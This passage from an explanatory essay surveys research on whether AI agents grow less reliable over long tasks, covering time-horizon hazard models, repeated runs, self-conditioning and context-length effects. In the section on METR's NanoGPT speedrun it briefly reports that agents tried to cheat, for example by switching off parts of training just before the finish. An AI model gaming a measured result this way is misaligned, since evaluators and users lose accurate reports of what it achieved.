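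Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a similar gap on the earlier suite, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes instead of the 93 that a constant hazard rate predicts. METR reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. Because Claude Opus 4.5 has the longer 50% horizon, a single half-life for each agent can't describe both results.

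### The case for a declining hazard

In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with task length. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). When κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. The hazard rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. At a κ of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task would be 40% of what it was after one hour.

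Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. The strongest models mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human testers had a κ of about 0.37. Larger and more capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no different. κ has a large effect on success rates for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, as these values from the formula show.

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 (human testers) |
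|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas agents continue to fail at a higher background rate. If so, an agent that has been working successfully for hours is more likely to succeed than one that has just started.

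In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord agreed that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since adding a parameter always improves the fit. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to the other agents'. Given its long 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon, he had expected its κ to be closer to the human value.

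The Weibull curve fits METR's data no better than METR's logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each was the better choice for seven models. The curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success but differ greatly at the extremes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve, and concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. Hamilton estimates that METR would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very high success rates.

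He also warns that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. This is a bigger problem for the idea of a declining hazard than the choice of curve is, because a κ below 1 may reflect differences between tasks rather than anything that happens during a task.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a declining hazard

METR's curve compares success rates on different tasks, from ten-minute ones to ten-hour ones, and doesn't show how the hazard changes during a single task. Even if every task had a constant hazard, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a curve on which the hazard appears to fall.

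Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 6% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 0.4% and 71%, or 36% overall. The risk of failure on each task stays constant as the agent works, but someone who treated the combined curve as a single process would conclude that 55% of runs fail in the first hour and only 21% of the remaining runs fail in the second. The agent hardly ever solves a hard task longer than an hour, so beyond that point the curve mostly reflects the easy tasks.

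Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 preprint by Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows that some mixture of constant hazards reproduces METR's curve exactly whenever β, the slope in METR's formula, is 1 or less. β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6.

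A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve too. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Z is the difficulty of the particular task, s sets the time scale, and k is the shape of the hazard within each task, whereas κ describes the average curve over many tasks. For both k and κ, a value below 1 means the hazard falls and a value above 1 means it rises. Given the right spread of difficulties, any k from β upwards can generate METR's curve. If β is 0.6, for example, k could be 0.6, 1 or 2, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. Similarly, a Weibull κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

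Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for the strongest models, so Hamilton's estimates could arise without the hazard declining within any task. Every model attempted the same mixture of tasks, so the mixture could also explain why κ is below 1 for every model, the pattern that convinced Ord.

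### Running the same task more than once

Repeated runs of each task provide additional information, while more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Two agents could both succeed in 50% of their runs on four-hour tasks even if Agent A has an even chance on every task and Agent B always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
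| A single run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs of the same task both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 75% | 50% |
| Four runs of the same task all succeed | 6% | 50% |
| At least one of four runs succeeds | 94% | 50% |

Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one does pass@k. (Here k is the number of runs, not the shape of the hazard.) For a task with success probability p and independent runs, pass^2 is p². For a set of tasks, pass^2 is the average of the tasks' p² values. Squaring the average p instead gives 25% for both agents, which is wrong for Agent B.

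The 25% applies to both agents when they attempt two unrelated tasks, because both of Agent B's tasks must then happen to be ones it can do. Ord's calculation for Monday and Tuesday is therefore correct for two separate jobs, but it doesn't give the chance that an agent will repeat Monday's success on the same task.

Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those, two runs would both succeed 42% of the time across all the tasks, which is closer to Agent B. But chance still affects whether a run succeeds. A reliability tracker at Princeton shows a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers, and Agent B would have no gap.

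### What agreement between runs implies about the hazard

METR's average curve slopes gently. Success might decline gently with length within every task, or it might drop steeply at a different length for each task and look gentle only when averaged. In the steep case, most tasks of a given length are either well within the agent's reach or well beyond it, so repeated runs of the same task mostly agree. High agreement therefore suggests a steep decline within tasks, and so a higher k.

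Zhao turns this into an equation. If one run of a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p², which in the model is e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent. So for every task, requiring two successes is exactly as hard as requiring one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks preserves this relationship:

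m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

Here S is the single-run success curve and m₂ is the chance that two runs both succeed. Under constant hazard, k is 1, so the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If k is 2, it equals the chance that one run of an 85-minute task succeeds.

The invented agent from the previous section, with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a β of 0.79, shows how precise the measurements have to be. If the hazard within tasks were constant, the agent would pass both of two runs on 37% of its 64-minute tasks. A k of 2 would give 43%, and complete agreement between runs would give 50%. The lowest value the model permits is 33%, so all declining hazards fall between 33% and 37%. With only a handful of runs per task, it is very difficult to distinguish a slow decline from a constant hazard.

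### Results from METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this method to both of METR's public releases, covering 33 models in the original and 20 in Time Horizon 1.1. In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval for k lies entirely below 1. Repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that hazards decline within tasks, but they don't rule it out for most models.

For the strongest models, some results suggest the opposite. The original release includes five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. When Zhao compares only runs launched in different batches, the estimates of k for these models range from about 2.3 to 4.1, and all five intervals are entirely above 1. In Time Horizon 1.1, nine of ten such models have intervals above 1 when all pairs of runs count. Only five of the ten have enough runs in separate batches to compare that way, and three of those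 have intervals above 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 1.9 from all pairs, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.4, and about 1.8 from separate batches, with an interval that just includes 1, which would mean a constant hazard.

Zhao also cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that compares single runs with sets of four. On average, the task length at which agents have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard within tasks would make it four times shorter, so the smaller difference also implies a k above 1, at about 1.6. This estimate uses the same runs, so it isn't independent confirmation.

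The finding of a rising hazard depends partly on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao keeps only the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that people completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models has an interval entirely above 1. This restriction discards most of the evidence about long tasks, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) relies on estimated times for most of them. But the median across all models also changes, corresponding to a k of about 1.5 on all tasks, 1.3 on those with measured times and 1.0 on those with estimated times. Since both subsets give a lower value than the whole, combining two different kinds of task may produce part of the effect. Zhao lists this as a possible explanation, along with errors in the human times, and hasn't identified which is responsible.

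The method also needs several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent apart from the task's own difficulty. If two runs fail because of the same server fault, they agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the hazard, and k comes out too high. Comparing separate batches removes faults confined to one batch but not those that several batches share. Zhao's check for such correlations is weak: in simulations with a modest correlation, it detected one at most 13% of the time.
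- The spread of task difficulty Z has to be the same at every length. METR would violate this if, for instance, its long tasks varied more in difficulty than its short ones.
- The tasks that have enough runs to enter the analysis have to be representative. If METR reran hard, long tasks more often than others, that could bias k.
- The average success curve has to follow METR's logistic formula. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found departs from it, although this matters less for the strongest models.

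The paper is a preprint by Zhao alone. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, code and writing, and Zhao reports checking their work personally. The negative result, that METR's curve can't show a declining hazard, rests on short proofs from established mathematics and doesn't depend on the data analysis. The positive result for the strongest models is much less secure, because Zhao did not correct for testing many models in many ways and a strong enough correlation between runs would overturn the result.

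Even if k is above 1, agents don't necessarily get worse as they work. That conclusion requires a ten-hour task to behave like a one-hour task that continues for nine more hours. METR's tasks aren't built that way, just as fixing the one-cent error isn't the first ten minutes of building the invoice export. A day-long task may need a harder idea from the start, in which case difficulty grows faster than human time and k exceeds 1 without any decline during the run. METR never observes the same task at more than one length, so its data fit both explanations equally well.

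## Testing whether an agent gets worse as it works

A lower success rate in longer runs doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets worse as it works, because failure also makes runs longer. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent that answers research questions by searching through documents succeeded in 97% of the 287 runs that ended within 20 actions, but in only 14% of the 170 runs that took 61 to 100 actions. An agent that can't find the answer keeps searching, which lengthens the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

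Counting the steps a person would need avoids this circularity. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) does this for tasks in phone apps and finds that GPT-5's success rate falls from 44% on the shortest group of tasks to 31% on the middle group and 14% on the longest. The groups contain different tasks, though, and the long ones may be harder from the first step.

A better test changes only the amount of work and scores every step. The invoicing company could ask an agent to read the free-text note on each invoice and record the payment terms, in batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 invoices in random order. If the agent is less accurate on the 900th invoice than on the 10th, it got worse during the run. If its accuracy stays the same, large batches contain more errors only because they contain more invoices.

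### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a test from simple addition. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. The model has all the knowledge it needs and each turn specifies the next step, so a failure can't be due to missing knowledge or a bad plan.

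A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one early slip would make every later answer wrong, and accuracy would seem to fall even if the model added perfectly from then on.

In the first experiment, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the run went on. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task demands no extra knowledge.

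### The effect of earlier mistakes

During such a run, the conversation gets longer and the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the model does worse than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the added length caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors, since the length stays the same.

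With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. Adding errors to the history made all of these models less accurate, including the largest, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, so greater size alone doesn't prevent self-conditioning.

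The experimenters chose where to put the errors, so this is good evidence that early mistakes cause later ones. In an ordinary run, one difficult stretch could produce both. The weak point is that adding up numbers in conversation differs from the work agents do, and a coding agent, for example, would write a two-line script for the sum.

The same paper also examines annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, whose tasks are closer to real work. It estimates that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resemble self-conditioning. In one failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. I would give these figures much less weight on their own, because nobody edited the agents' histories, and an agent that repeats a failing search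 may simply have no better idea.

### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the history were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh.

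Simpler remedies helped less. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made errors in the checks themselves. Taking a majority vote among many direct answers, using as many tokens as reasoning, improved results only slightly. Showing the model just its last few turns worked well, but only because the last total contains everything the next turn requires. A coding agent would do badly with the same limit because it needs information from its earlier work.

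Reasoning also increased how much the models could do in a single turn. In this version of the test, the model receives a list of words and reports one total, and its score is the length of the longest list it gets right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model scored above about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

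### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

If the error rate per addition is constant, those list lengths imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 99.81% of the words correctly and GPT-5 99.99%. A test of single additions would show barely any difference between the two models, yet GPT-5 could manage a list 18 times as long. According to the formula for accumulated errors, the achievable length grows rapidly as accuracy approaches 100%.

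| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Starting from 99% accuracy per step, successive doublings of task length require 99.5%, then 99.75%, then about 99.88%, so each takes a smaller improvement. On a benchmark of short tasks, this would look like progress slowing to a stop, which is the illusion in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. The steady doubling of METR's time horizons is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

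The table assumes a constant error rate, which the experiments in the same paper contradict for models that answer without reasoning.

### Sudden collapses

Reasoning models have their own limits. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three kinds of repetitive problem without access to tools. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table.

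For all 19 combinations of model and task, the data rule out the exponential decay that a constant error rate would produce. Accuracy stays close to perfect on short problems and then collapses around a length that ranges from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the curve for a problem of length N as

success = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the error rate on the shortest problems and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added position. Suppose β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.05. Success is then 92% at 25 positions, 58% at 50 and practically zero at 100, whereas a constant error rate of 0.1% would still give 90% at 100. Other curves with a similar bend fit the data about as well, so the formula describes the collapse without explaining it.

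These curves are steeper than an exponential. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the apparently declining hazard in METR's data, but it can't explain this, because mixing tasks with constant error rates always makes the curve flatter. The error rate per position must therefore rise with the length of the problem. Hou and colleagues scored only whole answers, so we can't tell whether the model gets worse as it moves through the string or handles every letter less accurately when the string is long. The models weren't running out of room. Each reply covered ten problems, but even 3,440 letters are far fewer than the 100,000 or more tokens that these models can take in.

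A model can carry out a long chain of exact steps if the surrounding software helps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, in 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The software makes the arithmetic reliable by having the model repeat the elementary operations and comparing the answers.

### When the later steps are harder

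An error rate can also rise because the work gets harder. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part of the task separately in 20 runs and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

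The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rates for copying and adding stayed roughly steady, although the data don't rule out a doubling. Duplicate detection got much worse, with the risk of a first error rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

On duplicates of equal difficulty, however, the model did no worse in the second half of the run. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Most of the late misses were codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 records, which can't happen early in a run. The model also mistook 39 new codes for old ones in the second half, compared with one in the first. By then it had far more codes to confuse them with, but Serval's design can't separate that effect from the effect of a longer context.

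In the invoice export, too, each piece of code the agent writes in the afternoon would have to agree with everything it wrote in the morning, so errors could become more common even if the agent's abilities hadn't changed.

In a follow-up, Serval secretly added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. All 20 runs continued from the wrong count and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, all 20 recovered within two steps. The lasting error differs from self-conditioning, in which a mistake makes new mistakes more likely, because the model still added one correctly at every step.

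### Longer versions of agent tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, using tasks closer to the work agents do. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, database queries and simulated robot arms. They lengthen a task either by inserting steps the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before changing a file, or by combining several independent tasks into one. The extension level is the number of resulting subtasks.

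Across more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, success fell with each extension and dropped sharply at some point. The drop came early on websites and later for operating-system and database tasks. The robot-arm results were:

| Length of task | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second level | 41% | 26% |
| Third level | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

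If the longest tasks consisted of four independent subtasks with a 93% chance of success each, the GPT-5 variants should have completed 74% of them, so errors accumulating at the original rate can't explain a result of 7%. Deterioration during the run can't explain it either, because in this domain the agent writes its entire plan before a simulator executes it and never sees the result of a movement. Longer plans are evidently much harder to write, at least for these models. The samples are small, since the percentages match nine tasks with three runs each.

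The website and operating-system tasks do involve a working loop, but Wang and colleagues chose starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the first drop would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories:

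- **Environment:** a page, file or object changes, or the agent doesn't notice that an action failed.
- **Instruction:** the request is ambiguous, or the agent overlooks part of it.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **History error accumulation:** the agent builds on an early mistake as if it were correct.
- **False assumption:** the agent takes something for granted without checking it.
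- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context.
- **Memory limitation:** the information has dropped out of the context.

The first four account for 72.5% of the failures. The categories overlap, so one run can belong in several, and when two human experts labelled the same 40 failures, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that better models alone are unlikely to fix them. The study tested two model families from 2025, so it can't establish the second claim, which would require comparing model generations.

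*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on tasks of up to 32 steps. In three families of tasks, the model tracks account balances, follows the value of a variable or applies a series of edits to a string. In the fourth, it uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes, each revealing the next. A geometric curve, the pattern expected from a constant error rate, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate stayed steady and then fell sharply.

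The chain task produced some of the steepest falls.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, it would have completed about 76% of sixteen-step chains, but it completed only 13%. Judging by the percentages, each figure probably comes from about 15 attempts, which is enough to show a gap this large but too few to show precisely how success falls as chains get longer.

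Some of Mittal's other conclusions are less well supported. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But if one wrong balance makes the following balances wrong too, accuracy will fall even when the model handles each new operation as well as before. The projections for well-known benchmarks also don't follow from the stated figures. A reliability of 61% per step gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper reports 42%.

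Mittal also found that success fell faster when the model saw a shortened history, and concluded that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But shortening the history removed the model's own earlier work along with the excess text, so the comparison changed two things at once.

### Practice on short tasks

One explanation for these results is that models are trained on few long tasks, because an eight-hour task occupies computers for hours and produces only one result to learn from. A model may therefore have had much less practice with the two-hundredth action of a task than with the first twenty.

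The most direct evidence comes from *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which compares command-line agents trained with length limits from 4K to 16K, presumably in tokens. Agents trained at 4K tended to give up too early, those at around 12K kept working productively, and those at 16K often carried on for too long. The length of the training examples therefore changes how an agent behaves in a long run, as the explanation predicts, but longer examples didn't help on every task.

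*SERO* (2026) reports on agents that learned simulated household chores through reinforcement learning. With one standard training method, they succeeded on about 90% of both short chores (at most five steps) and long ones (seven or more) in familiar settings. In new settings, they succeeded on 89% of short chores and 84% of long ones. These results are weak evidence that practice removes the penalty for length, because a chore counts as long at only seven steps and the margins of error are as large as the differences.

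The loss of self-conditioning in reasoning models also points to training, though the deletion of old reasoning could explain it equally well. The collapses that Hou and colleagues found are harder to explain this way. Models have certainly produced many texts longer than 344 letters in training, so the length itself can't be unfamiliar, but they may have had little practice at repeating one operation hundreds of times without a tool.

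A decisive test would be to train some copies of a model on short tasks and others on an equal amount of long work of the same kind, then compare them at every task length. Developers could run this test, but they rarely publish how long their training tasks are.

### Whether more time helps

Extra time helped human experts more than it helped AI agents in METR's RE-Bench study from 2024. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long obsolete, but METR has since revisited whether giving agents more time helps, using newer models and a measure in dollars.

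The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The budget includes human labour, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure very uncertain.

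Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work should buy about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The highest horizon implies a gain of about 1.3% from the first $3,300, because people would achieve that much for the same money. No agent finished much above 1.5%, so the remaining $6,700 could have added very little, and a larger budget helped agents only up to a point.

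This doesn't prove that the agents' work deteriorated. They may have run out of good ideas, since people had already improved the program 78 times. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project in principle, but that most amounted to adjusting settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR didn't test people working with agents, or newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends.

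### Persisting, giving up and keeping time

How much an agent gains from extra time depends partly on when it abandons an approach. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work, so pursuing a failing idea is a mistake only if the agent continues after the evidence shows that it's failing. In the HORIZON runs, one web agent tried to open a page at an address that wasn't responding, noted the error, and tried the same address two more times.

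*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* shows that command-line agents can ruin finished work by persisting. On a web-scraper task, agents trained at 16K often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script. On a text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 rounds of action, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to establish which agent is better at that task. Persistence also helped the 16K agent on tasks where it had to recover from errors, so a general instruction to try harder, or to stop sooner, would help on some tasks and hurt on others.

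An agent needs a correct view of its own progress. In other runs, the 16K agents checked only the rough features of a result and stopped while it still had faults. Sinha and colleagues also counted misjudged progress among the failure labels resembling self-conditioning, since an agent that wrongly reports a step as finished will later read its own report and plan as if the step were done.

Time is even harder for an agent to judge. An agent can tell how long it has been working only if the scaffold puts the time in its prompt or the agent runs a command to check. Counting its actions gives a poor estimate, because one command may take a second and another may train a model for an hour. An experiment could give agents the same task and deadline, with and without a visible clock, to measure how much bad timing contributes to their small gains from large budgets.

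## Checking whether the agent has lost information it was given

An agent can also go wrong late in a run because it no longer has, or no longer uses, something it knew at the start. Suppose the developer adds a sentence to her request for the invoice export: "Don't build on the old reporting module, because we're retiring it next month." In the fourth hour, the agent builds on it anyway. It could have lost her instruction in any of three ways:

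- The instruction is still in the context window, above 150,000 tokens of code and test output, but the model doesn't act on it.
- The scaffold has compacted the history into a summary that omits the instruction or changes its meaning.
- A new session or a second agent has taken over the work and received the task without the instruction.

To find out which it was, the developer needs the exact prompt the model received just before the mistake. If her sentence is there, the model had it and didn't use it. If an earlier prompt in the same session contained it and this one doesn't, the scaffold removed it. If only another session or agent had it, the handover left it out. If it appears in no prompt, nobody gave it to the agent.

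### Instructions still in the context window

Finding a sentence in a long prompt and using it are separate abilities. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured both on the same short maths, coding and multiple-choice problems. They separated the facts in each problem from the question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In one test the model had to recite the facts and the question word for word, and in the other it had to solve the problem.

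At the full length, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%. Du and colleagues had put the facts at the beginning of the prompt, where they are easiest to find. Earlier studies had mostly attributed such drops in accuracy to retrieval, which is harder when the relevant text is in the middle. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the software prevented the model from attending to the filler, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

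Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on school maths problems, 3 on coding and 1 on multiple choice, while Gemini improved 6 points on the maths. Claude 3.5 was an exception and fell 68 points on multiple choice. The tests put single questions to older models, so they are weak evidence of how much a current agent loses over a day. But they show that asking an agent to repeat an instruction is a poor test of whether it will follow it.

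Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the developer's problem in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They took 56 web tasks that an agent had already completed and split each in two, so that the second half depended on the first. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near a certain airport and later be asked for restaurants "near that airport". Between the halves, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens long.

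Without the inserted records, the four models succeeded 40 to 50% of the time. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The often-quoted drop to below 10% is therefore the worst case.

Chung and colleagues also recorded whether the agent returned to the right website, and they treat a return as evidence that it had retrieved the earlier task. The table combines the results across history lengths, which go up to only 75,000 tokens for Llama 4.

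| Model | Didn't return to the right website | Returned but failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Llama 4 | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 21% | 7% |

Most of the decline came from agents failing to return to the right website. GPT-4.1 returned to it in 28% of runs. If it had then succeeded at its original rate of 44.4%, it would have completed about 12% of the tasks, but it completed only 7%. Agents that failed to return often continued the last inserted task. For example, an agent that should have been finding a park map for Six Flags in Mexico might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp.

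However, whenever the experimenters inserted records, they also moved the browser to the last page of the last inserted task, so part of the drop may come from starting on the wrong website. That could confuse an agent with a short history too. Running the second half from the wrong page with nothing inserted would separate the two effects.

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested newer models on 15 kinds of office task, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. They kept each request the same but increased the data the agent had to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Over that range, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 72% to 21.3%.

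Lost information alone doesn't explain falls this large, because the work grew along with the data. A timetable with more courses has more rows to get wrong. The longest setting also exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's limit of 200,000 tokens, so the software cut the oldest text from the prompt.

The individual failures are more informative. In one, the agent changed the column names in a file despite an instruction not to. In another, it correctly read a vibration value of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. In a third, it fetched the first 100 products of a catalogue with more than 200, found no match and stopped. The third agent had never seen the rest of the catalogue, so it hadn't lost any information, but its final result would look much the same to a user as if it had.

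### Long outputs and large codebases

A single tool call can also fill the context window, for instance by returning the source code of a whole web page. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications. Depending on the model, about 15 to 35% of runs contained an overlong tool output. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, and a few did about as well as in the others.

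Li and colleagues note that the tasks with overlong outputs are often logically simple, such as comparing prices, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. But the long outputs were not assigned at random, and an agent that requests an entire database when it needs three rows may already be handling the task badly. To isolate the effect of output length, an experimenter could have the same tool call return either the relevant rows alone or the same rows within a long page.

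*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2025) seems to contradict all of this. It tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,000 software scenarios with codebases of 10,000 to 1 million tokens and conversations of up to 50 turns. The models' comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every codebase size.

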